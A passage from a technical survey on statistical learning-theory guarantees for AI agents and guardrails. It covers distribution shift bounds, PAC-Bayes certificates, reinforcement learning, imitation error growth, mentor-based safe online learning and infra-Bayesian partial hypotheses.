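The best-known result on changed distributions avoids density ratios. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, compare the two distributions only through the rules in the class. For each pair of rules, take the difference between how often they disagree on labelled actions and how often they disagree in deployment. Let Δ be the largest such difference. Then every rule h in the class satisfies

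risk of h in deployment ≤ risk of h on the labelled distribution + Δ + λ,

where λ is the lowest total of the two risks that any single rule attains.

To prove this, let h* be the rule that attains λ. If h is wrong about a deployment action, either h* is also wrong or the two rules disagree. The deployment risk of h is therefore at most the deployment risk of h* plus the rate at which the two rules disagree in deployment. That rate is at most Δ higher than their rate of disagreement on the labelled distribution. They can disagree on a labelled example only when at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement on the labelled distribution is at most the sum of their risks there. Combining these bounds gives the theorem.

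A developer can estimate Δ from unlabelled actions, which are easy to collect. For the 1,000 rules of the running example, a union bound over all pairs puts the estimate within 5.9 percentage points of the truth with 10,000 actions from each distribution, and within 0.6 points with a million from each. If Δ is at most three points, the certified 1.65% becomes 4.65% plus λ.

λ is the difficult term. Suppose 10% of proposals delete a temporary directory, which was harmless when people labelled the data. After a software update, the same directory holds customer records. The agent proposes the same actions as before, so Δ is zero. But the guardrail's risk may have risen by ten percentage points, and only λ reflects this, because every rule misjudges those actions either before the update or after it.

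A small λ means that some rule in the class is nearly right in both settings. This is weaker than realizability, since the rule may make some errors, but it is still an assumption about how well the class fits the world. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) says that λ cannot be estimated and reflects how hard the adaptation problem is. For this reason, Ben-David and colleagues accept bounds that are relative to the best joint rule. Estimating λ requires labels from deployment, and a developer who has enough of those can compute a new certificate from them. Even a few such labels can improve training, and Ben-David and colleagues show how to weight them against the older data.

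The bound of Germain and colleagues has no λ, but the problem remains. Its density ratio is defined over pairs of actions and labels. In the directory example, the deletion never occurred with the label "harmful" before the update, so the whole 10% counts toward η and cannot be detected from unlabelled data.

### Examples that depend on earlier ones

Independence is a stronger condition than the PAC-Bayes proof needs. Seldin, Laviolette and colleagues (2011), in *PAC-Bayesian Inequalities for Martingales*, let each example depend on all the earlier ones. They require only that a rule's expected loss on the next example, given everything so far, is always the same number b(h). With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q then satisfies

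kl( L̂(Q), b(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln((n + 1)/δ) ) / n,

where b(Q) is the average of b(h) over rules drawn from Q. The proof works because each observed loss minus its expected value has an average of zero, whatever happened before. A running total of such terms is called a martingale. The right-hand side is the same as in Seeger's bound, so the certificate for the running example is again 1.75%.

The expected loss of an agent's actions is seldom constant. For example, its proposals may become much more dangerous once it has obtained an administrator's password. Another theorem by Seldin and colleagues allows the expected loss to change at every step, and bounds the gap between the average observed loss and the average of these expected losses. For one rule chosen from 1,000 and evaluated on 10,000 actions, the bound is about 2.3 percentage points, the same as for independent data. A rule that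 erred on 1% of the actions therefore had an average expected loss of at most 3.3% over those actions.

The 3.3% applies only to steps the agent has already taken. The theorem places no limit on the expected loss of the next step. It also evaluates every rule on the actions the agent proposed under the guardrail in place at the time, but the agent might have proposed other actions under a different guardrail.

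The standard bound also requires the developer to fix the number of labels in advance. If the developer checks the certificate after every batch and stops when it is low enough, the stated confidence no longer applies. *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) gives a general method for deriving anytime-valid bounds, which hold no matter when the developer stops. Many such bounds use Ville's inequality, as the Bayesian proof did.

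*More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) shows that a union bound over sample sizes does nearly as well. For example, the developer can assign δ/(n(n + 1)) to each sample size n, because these shares add up to δ. With 10,000 labels, this raises the 1.65% certificate to about 2.05%. Some of the sharpest bounds only require replacing the term ln(2√n/δ) with ln(√(π(n + 1))/δ), which keeps the certificate at about 1.65%. Watching the data therefore loosens the bound little or not at all, but a change in the distribution still invalidates it.

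### Reweighting old data for a new agent

A developer who knows how likely the old and new agents are to propose each recorded action can correct the data directly. Multiplying each loss by the action's density ratio gives

Σ S(a) × ( T(a)/S(a) ) × ℓ(a) = Σ T(a)ℓ(a),

so the average weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the risk in deployment. This method, called importance weighting, needs no labels from the new agent. It does need every action the new agent might take to have had some chance of appearing in the old data.

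If no ratio exceeds 10, the weighted losses lie between 0 and 10. The developer can divide them by 10, apply the Seeger–Maurer bound and multiply the result by 10. When the weighted error rate is 1%, this gives a certificate of about 3.9%, compared with 16.5% from multiplying the old certificate of 1.65% by 10.

Seldin and colleagues point out that the developer may even adapt the sampling as data come in, for example by sampling more often where errors seem likely. The weights correct for each change, so the expected weighted loss stays constant, as their first theorem requires. With their slightly larger logarithmic term, the certificate would be about 4.4%.

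If both agents are language models, a developer with access to them can compute the weights from their token probabilities, but nobody can compute weights for a change in users or attackers. The weights also multiply over a sequence of actions, so if a new agent is 10% more likely than the old one to take each of 100 recorded steps, the weight of the whole sequence is about 14,000.

### A whole episode as one example

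*PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) treats an entire run in a randomly drawn environment as a single example, which keeps the examples independent even though a robot's actions affect what it sees next. The environment includes everything outside the robot, such as obstacle positions, gusts of wind and the starting position. A policy is a rule that turns sensor readings into actions. The policy and the environment together determine the whole run, and its cost is a number between 0 and 1.

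This turns the problem into ordinary PAC-Bayes, with environments in place of labelled actions and policies in place of rules. The actions within a run may depend on one another in any way, but the environments must be independent draws from one distribution. The developer must also be able to compute the loss of any policy in each environment, usually by simulation.

In one experiment, a simulated ground robot drove at 2.5 metres per second among 20 to 40 cylinders, steering by a sensor that measured distances along 20 rays. Each run lasted five seconds and had a cost of 1 if the robot hit anything. Majumdar and colleagues put a uniform prior on 50 steering policies and chose the posterior that minimised the bound. The table gives their results at 99% confidence.

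| Training environments | Certified collision rate | Actual rate over 100,000 new environments |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

The method also works for larger policies. A neural network that chose how a robot arm should grasp objects was trained on 2,000 simulated objects. Its certified success rate was 70.6%, and it succeeded on 82.0% of 1,000 new objects.

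Majumdar and colleagues then trained policies for a small drone in 1,000 simulated environments, with a certified success rate of 88.6%. The real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. This result is consistent with the certificate but is weak evidence for it, because from two failures in 20 trials we can only conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 28%. The certificate itself applies to the simulated environments.

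They also allow deployment environments to come from a different distribution, if its KL divergence from the training distribution is at most a known number B. The collision rate in deployment is then at most the largest p' for which kl(p', p) ≤ B, where p is the certified rate in training. In their test, the obstacles in deployment were larger and B was 0.0819 nats. With 5,000 training environments, the larger obstacles raised the certified collision rate from 7.0% to 19.7%, while the actual rate with them was about 8.2%. They knew B because they had chosen both distributions, which a developer releasing a system to the public cannot do.

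For an AI agent, the environment would be a user's request and the files and tools the agent can reach, and the cost would be 1 if anything harmful happened during the task. If an agent and guardrail fixed in advance completed 10,000 test tasks without harm, their certified harm rate would be at most about 0.03% per task, however many actions each task involved. But the tasks would no longer be independent if the agent's changes to files in one task affected the next. Their distribution would also change if attackers studied the guardrail and adapted their requests to it.

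### Certificates for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to earn rewards. The basic PAC-Bayes inequality assumes bounded losses and independent examples, and *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning data typically violate both assumptions. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026), a review of robot learning, also calls the statistical properties of the data-generating process central to a meaningful guarantee. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) lists many martingale versions of the bound, including one for unbounded losses.

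Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, argue that martingales do not arise naturally in these problems and use the mixing time τ instead. This is the number of steps after which the system's state hardly depends on where it started. They bound the return, the total reward of an episode when a reward t steps later counts γᵗ times as much. With T recorded episodes of H steps each and rewards between 0 and R, every posterior Q satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

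true return ≥ estimated return − √( R²(1 − γ²ᴴ)/(T(1 − γ²)) × τ × (KL(Q‖P) + ln(√2/δ)) ).

Suppose γ is 0.99 and R is 1, so the return lies between 0 and 100. With 1,000 long episodes, a KL divergence of 10 nats and 95% confidence, the margin is about 8 if the mixing time is 100 steps and about 26 if it is 1,000. In earlier bounds of this kind, the required amount of data grew as 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which is 100 million here. Zitouni and colleagues reduced the growth to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100.

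They tested the bound on four simulated walking and running tasks, recomputing it every 20,000 steps and using it to guide training. The certified returns rose as the policies improved, and on one task they became informative within 100,000 steps. The policies performed about as well as those trained with the standard algorithm that the method extends.

The certificate is valid only if τ is set no lower than the true mixing time. Zitouni and colleagues estimate τ from how quickly rewards and other signals stop being correlated over time, and take the largest estimate so far. They acknowledge that too low a value makes the bound overconfident. Fully empirical estimates currently require a finite number of states or specific assumptions about the system. For some systems the true mixing time is infinite, for example when an early action permanently determines which of two conditions the system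 ends up in.

Their recorded episodes may come from a different policy, so they use importance weights and cap the largest. Capping can only lower an estimated return, which keeps a lower bound on the return valid. But capping would also lower a direct estimate of harm, which could hide harm in heavily weighted episodes. A developer would have to give each harmless episode a reward of 1, compute a lower bound on the expected reward, and subtract it from 1, so that any probability lost through capping counts as harm.

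### Errors that grow with the length of a task

A model that imitates recorded behaviour also changes its own data. During training, it continues from the demonstrator's earlier steps, but in use it continues from its own, which may include mistakes. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that the effect of these mistakes depends on realizability.

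They study next-token prediction, which chooses the model with the lowest total log loss over all the steps in the data. They measure the result by the squared Hellinger distance D² between the sequences that the model generates and those of the demonstrator:

D²(p, q) = Σ ( √p(x) − √q(x) )².

The model's probability of producing a harmful sequence exceeds the demonstrator's by at most D. If one of the |Π| models in the class matches the demonstrator exactly, an earlier theorem by Foster, Block and Misra states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen model satisfies

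D² ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ) / n,

where n is the number of recorded sequences. With 1,000 models, 10,000 sequences and 95% confidence, D is at most 0.045. The model therefore produces harmful sequences at most 4.5 percentage points more often than the demonstrator, whether each sequence has ten steps or a million.

Without realizability, this no longer holds. Rohatgi and colleagues construct classes in which the best model's squared distance is at most ε², but next-token prediction yields a model with a squared distance of at least a constant times ε²H, capped at a constant, where H is the number of steps.

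An example shows how length causes this. Suppose the demonstrator never causes harm, but a recording fault fills one sequence in 10,000 with 1,000 random characters. Model A matches the demonstrator on everything else but gives each random character a tenth of its true probability. This raises its log loss by 1,000 × ln 10, or about 2,300 nats, on each faulty sequence, and so by 0.23 nats on average. Model B reproduces the faults correctly but causes harm in 18% of its sequences. It therefore gives the real sequences only 82% of their true probability, which adds 0.20 nats to its loss. Model B thus has the lower next-token prediction loss. If the sequences had 100 characters instead, the faults would add only 0.023 nats to model A's loss, and model A would have a much lower loss than model B.

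For next-token prediction, Rohatgi and colleagues prove an upper bound that holds if the demonstrator is never more than W times as likely to take a step as any model in the class predicts. Up to constant factors, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

D² ≤ ( ln(|Π|/δ) + ln W × ln(1/δ) ) / n + ( H ln W / δ ) × D*²,

where D*² is the squared distance of the best model in the class. More data reduces the first term but not the second. Training on separate parts of the data and then choosing among the resulting models removes the factor 1/δ from the second term, but not the factor H.

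Enough information is available to avoid the growth with H. The ρ-estimator, due to Baraud and Birgé, compares models by their probabilities for whole sequences and limits how much any one sequence can count. In the example, the faulty sequences could then add at most 0.0001 to the average score against model A. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this estimator satisfies, again up to constant factors,

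D² ≤ ln(|Π|/δ)/n + D*².

This guarantee is still relative, and the developer knows neither D* nor λ. The estimator is also impractical, because it has to find the model that does best in its worst comparison with any other model.

No method that fits one step at a time can do as well. For any such method, some class and demonstrator make the expected D² at least a constant times H × D*², even with unlimited data. In the construction that proves this, D*² is only 2 to the power −H, so the error is tiny for long sequences. The theorem rules out a better general factor, but it doesn't show that practical models must have large errors.

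Other fast methods are also limited. Rohatgi and colleagues consider simple models that predict each token from a weighted sum of fixed features. They assume learning parity with noise is hard, meaning no fast algorithm can find a hidden set of bits from noisy reports of whether their sum is odd or even. Under this assumption, no fast algorithm can achieve a factor that stays constant or grows only as a power of ln H. The theorem does not rule out a factor such as √H.

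When there are only two possible tokens, more computation can reduce the factor. Rohatgi and colleagues divide each sequence into blocks of K steps and apply a version of the ρ-estimator to each block, which lowers the factor from H to H/K. For any fixed K, the running time is polynomial in H, but it rises steeply with K. If K is set to H^(1/3), the factor falls to H^(2/3), but the running time grows faster than any power of H. For a sequence of 1,000 steps, this choice means blocks of 10 steps and a factor of 100 instead of 1,000.

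## Can a safe mentor or a partly correct model replace the true hypothesis?

A guarantee relative to a demonstrator or a mentor becomes absolute once the developer has a bound on the harm that the demonstrator or mentor causes. A mentor is a person or trusted program that the learner can ask for help.

### Regret against a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a learner that meets T inputs one after another. For each input it either chooses an action or queries the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff of an action is the probability that it avoids a catastrophe (irreparable harm), given that none has happened so far. Multiplying the T payoffs gives the probability of getting through all T steps safely. The regret is

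regret = product of the mentor's payoffs − product of the learner's payoffs.

If the mentor would cause a catastrophe with probability m and the expected regret is at most r, then

probability that the learner causes a catastrophe ≤ m + r.

With m at 1% and r at 0.5%, the limit is 1.5%. Most bounds in online learning add up losses instead of multiplying payoffs, and let the total regret grow like √T. After a million steps √T is 1,000, which doesn't limit a probability because probabilities never exceed 1. Plaut and colleagues therefore want the total regret to approach zero as T grows. They also want the share of steps on which the learner queries the mentor to approach zero, because a learner that always asked would have no regret but would save the mentor no work.

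The learner never observes payoffs, because people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It has to infer from the mentor's answers which actions are safe. This requires an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. Under this assumption, copying the mentor's action for an input x' when the input is x lowers the payoff by at most L times the distance between x and x'.

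### Why a few queries are not enough

Even with local generalization, a learner that queries its mentor less and less often can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof uses inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, an interval it divides into many small sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is perfectly safe and which is slightly dangerous. The mentor's answer in one section gives no information about any other, so the learner has to guess in every section where it has not queried.

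Suppose there are a million inputs, 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries, and L is 1. At least 9,000 sections never get a query, and the learner chooses the dangerous action for about half of the inputs there, or 450,000 in all. Local generalization keeps the average danger of each such action to 0.000025. But these risks add up to 11.25, so the learner's chance of never causing a catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000. The mentor never causes a catastrophe because it knows the safe action in every section.

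The number of sections has to be well above the number of queries but well below T. With a million sections, each mistake would do so little harm that the learner would survive with probability at least 61%. If the number of queries grows more slowly than T, the number of sections can be chosen between the two so that the worst-case regret approaches 1.

### When the learner can succeed

The mentor in this construction follows a rule that becomes more complicated as T grows. Plaut and colleagues prove that the learner can succeed if the mentor's rule comes from a class simple enough to learn. Their algorithm keeps a weight on each policy in the class. It queries the mentor at random on a small share of steps and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer. On the other steps, it draws a policy according to the weights and checks whether the mentor took the action that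 policy would take in an earlier query on a similar input. If so, it follows the policy. Otherwise, it queries the mentor.

When the algorithm still makes a mistake, it is copying an action that the mentor took on a similar input, so local generalization limits the harm. As T grows, the algorithm makes more mistakes, but each one does less harm. If a single number describes each input, a million steps lead to roughly 100 mistakes that each add at most about 0.0001 to the regret, ignoring constants and logarithms. The total regret is then about 1%.

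The guarantee depends on the following assumptions.

- The mentor follows a fixed policy, with one action for each input, and the learner knows a class that contains this policy.
- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best learner when some policy in the class is always right. Alternatively, the class has a finite VC dimension and the inputs are smooth, meaning that no set of inputs is ever more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution.
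- Local generalization holds for some numerical description of the inputs, and the learner can measure distances in that description.
- The mentor is available whenever the learner asks, and answers before the learner acts.

The second assumption excludes some very simple classes. Thresholds on a risk score have a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension, so the theorem covers them only if the inputs are smooth. An attacker who can choose the exact input may violate that condition. Without local generalization, no learner can succeed in general, even with smooth inputs and a finite VC dimension.

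The number of queries depends heavily on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe an input. The table applies the theorem's rates to a million steps, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions n | Queries in a million steps | Regret after a million steps | Steps needed for a regret of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 10⁶ |
| 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 | 10⁴² |
| 100 | 966,000 | 0.93 | 10⁴⁰² |

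An AI agent's situation would surely take more than ten numbers to describe, so for any realistic T the learner would query the mentor on nearly every step. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing, which the learner takes when an input looks unfamiliar. Its regret bound also grows exponentially with the dimension.

### When actions change what comes next

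The definition of regret above uses the mentor's payoffs on the inputs the learner meets. If the learner drives onto a frozen lake where nobody could avoid an accident, the mentor's payoffs fall along with the learner's and the regret stays small. The m in the bound is therefore the mentor's probability of catastrophe in situations the learner has created, which may be much higher than when the mentor is in control.

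*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) removes this weakness. The learner now earns rewards in an environment that is never reset, where its actions change the state, sometimes irreversibly. Regret is how much more total reward the mentor would have earned than the learner in a separate run from the same starting state. A learner that drives onto the ice now has high regret if the mentor would have stayed on the road.

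The proof splits this regret into the reward lost because the learner reaches worse states than the mentor would have, and the reward lost because it takes worse actions in those states. If C bounds the learner's regret in the catastrophe problem (with payoffs summed instead of multiplied), the first part is at most T × C and the second at most C, so the total is at most (T + 1) × C. Since C approaches zero as T grows, the average loss per step does too.

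This result applies to harm if the reward is 1 on every step before a catastrophe and 0 afterwards. The learner's probability of having already caused a catastrophe, averaged over the T steps, then exceeds the mentor's by a margin that approaches zero. A developer can measure m, which refers to the mentor working alone. If the mentor has completed 300 comparable deployments without a catastrophe, m is at most about 1% with 95% confidence, by the 3/n rule.

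The 2025 result works with any online learning algorithm that makes few enough mistakes, and it slightly improves the query rate. Plaut and colleagues concede that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" in high dimensions. They also point out that measuring distances perfectly amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

### Realizability of the mentor

In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues use "realizability" for the assumption that the class contains the mentor's policy. The class then has to contain a true account of the mentor's behavior, but not of the world. This is a weaker requirement, since an experienced driver may follow fairly simple rules even in traffic that nobody could model exactly.

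This assumption is also easier to test, because the developer can collect as many of the mentor's answers as the budget allows. If no policy in the class reproduces them all, the assumption is false. This would happen with a person who gives different answers on different days or relies on information the learner does not receive. But the theorem requires a policy that matches the mentor exactly, and a finite number of answers cannot prove that one exists. Suppose the best policy disagrees with the mentor on 1% of a million inputs. Even after finding that policy, the learner may make 10,000 mistakes. With one-dimensional inputs and an L of 1, each mistake by the 2025 algorithm can add as much as 0.001 to the regret. The bound on the total regret would then be about 10, which is vacuous because a probability cannot exceed 1.

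Some mentor-based guarantees also assume that the world is realizable. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) design a Bayesian agent whose real rewards lie between 0 and 1 but whose prior allows for a reward far below zero. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from an unfamiliar plan and a lot to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted reward falls too low, and at random times that become less frequent.

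Ebtekar and Cohen prove that an event that a short enough program can recognise won't happen under the agent's control unless it has already happened under a mentor's. But the agent's model class has to include the true environment with a positive prior weight, as in the Bayesian bound on harm. The theorem also doesn't cover harms that only a long program could recognise.

### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

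Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, also weakens realizability by letting each hypothesis describe only part of the world. In Appel and Kosoy (2025), *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, a hypothesis M assigns a credal set M(a) to each action a. A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions over what the learner may observe, where "convex" means that the set includes every mixture of its members. M is true if the real distribution lies in M(a) at every step, whatever happened before. The distribution may change from step to step within the set, even in response to the learner.

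An action's value under M is its expected reward in the worst case:

value of a under M = lowest expected reward under any distribution in M(a).

If M is true, the learner's regret over T steps is

regret = T × (highest value of any action under M) − expected total reward.

In an earlier example, the class contained one theory with a 1% rate of harm and another with a 5% rate. If the true rate is 3%, both are false. A hypothesis whose credal set contains every rate from 1% to 5% would be true, and would remain true if the rate drifted between 2% and 4%. It would be false if the rate were 20%.

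Suppose an agent can use any of ten tools for a task, and its reward is 1 if the task causes no harm and 0 otherwise. Under the first hypothesis, tool 1 causes harm at most 2% of the time and the other nine tools may do anything. The other nine hypotheses are the same except that each concerns a different tool. Only one of the ten has to be true. Since the best value under every hypothesis is 0.98,

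average rate of harm ≤ 2% + regret/T.

This guarantee is absolute because every hypothesis in the class includes a tool with a low rate of harm. With ten tools, a standard algorithm has a regret of about √(10T) over T tasks, ignoring constants, which adds about 0.3 percentage points to the rate of harm after a million tasks.

Partial hypotheses are more useful when there are infinitely many actions. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives the example of a doctor who adjusts a patient's doses every month. Past studies show how the doses affect two of the patient's three symptoms, apart from a few unknown numbers that differ between patients. Each hypothesis fixes these numbers and leaves open the third symptom, which nobody can predict. Kosoy's algorithm does nearly as well as the best fixed doses would if the third symptom always behaved in the worst possible way. Its regret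 against that benchmark over T months grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors.

### How the learner finds a true partial hypothesis

Bayes' rule needs exact probabilities, which a credal set doesn't provide. For a finite class, Appel and Kosoy's algorithm instead simulates a prediction market with one bettor per hypothesis. If a hypothesis is true, its bettor makes money on average whenever the market's prediction lies outside the hypothesis's credal set. The algorithm chooses predictions that keep the bettors' total wealth constant whatever the outcome, so no bettor can keep winning forever. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared distances between the predictions and the true hypothesis's credal sets therefore add up to at most ln(2|H|/δ), where |H| is the number of hypotheses. Distance here means Hellinger distance, scaled to be at most 1. For 1,000 hypotheses and 95% confidence,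 the bound is 10.6, however many steps the learner takes.

One more bettor guards against overly optimistic predictions. Suppose a true hypothesis implies that a tool's average reward is at least 0.7, and the actual average is 0.8. A prediction of 0.9 is too high but consistent with the hypothesis, so the hypothesis's own bettor never profits from the error. The extra bettor makes money whenever predicted rewards are too high, which forces the predictions down.

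Appel and Kosoy apply the method to tasks of H steps with S possible states and A actions, where an adversary picks the distribution of each next state from a credal set. The regret after T tasks is of order H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors. With ten steps, ten states and five actions, reducing the average regret to 0.01 per task would take about five billion tasks, ignoring constants. Their algorithm is also too slow for large problems. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the first fast algorithm with regret of order √T, for hypotheses that restrict the average outcome through linear equations. It also shows that several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard.

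No algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T in the worst case, even for these linear hypotheses. Over a million tasks, the learner may cause on the order of 1,000 more harmful outcomes than the worst case under the true hypothesis would allow. Such a guarantee may be acceptable for mistakes people can undo, but it is useless for catastrophes, where Plaut and colleagues need total regret to approach zero.

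### Credal sets for labelled data

*Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana and colleagues, 2024) uses credal sets for a different purpose, to represent the distributions from which the data may come. The hypotheses are ordinary rules. A developer builds the credal set from several earlier data sets, each with its own distribution. For a finite class with no perfect rule, the relative guarantee has a margin of at most 4.6 points in the running example, the same as before. If deployment follows another distribution in the set, the margin grows by the set's diameter η, the largest difference between the probabilities that two of its distributions assign to the same event.

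One simple credal set contains every distribution in which 97% of actions come from a known source and the other 3% come from anywhere. Its diameter is three percentage points. The same reasoning applies to an absolute guarantee, so adding the diameter to a certificate of 1.65% gives 4.65% for any distribution in the set, even if an attacker chooses the 3% of actions.

Caprio and colleagues assume that the true distribution belongs to the credal set. They cite statistical tests of this assumption but leave to future work a guarantee that it holds. Such tests can show that more than 3% of actions have changed, but they can't rule out such a change when possible actions far outnumber samples. *Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty* (2024) sketches a related bound that requires some rule to make no errors under at least one distribution in the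 set. That rule may still err on the actual data if they came from another distribution in the set.

### The price of leaving things open

Kosoy and Pathak state that their class must still contain a true hypothesis. A developer can always meet this requirement by adding a hypothesis under which anything may happen. But every action then has a worst-case value of zero, so a guarantee of doing at least that well rules nothing out. Larger credal sets make it more likely that some hypothesis is true, but the developer learns less if one is.

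A narrow claim about one tool is much easier to test than a complete theory of the world. If tool 1 causes 100 harmful outcomes in 10,000 trials, a 2% limit on its rate of harm looks safe, but the hypothesis requires that limit to hold at every future step, including after an attacker has studied the tool. Past trials can't establish that, so the developer needs another reason to believe it, such as a restriction on what the tool can do.

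The other drawback is caution. Suppose an eleventh tool causes harm only 0.1% of the time, but no hypothesis restricts it. Its worst-case value is zero, so an agent that chooses by worst-case value will never use it. An ordinary Bayesian agent would average over its theories about the tool and might try it. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian learner for simple problems in which the state doesn't change. The learner had lower worst-case regret than standard agents in an environment with this kind of uncertainty.

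A mentor can reduce this caution. "Handing a decision to the mentor causes harm at most 1% of the time" is a partial hypothesis, and the developer can test it on the mentor's record before deployment. The agent then has one option with a good worst-case value from the start, and it can watch what the mentor does with the eleventh tool. But until some hypothesis constrains that tool's effects, the agent has to leave every decision about using it to the mentor.
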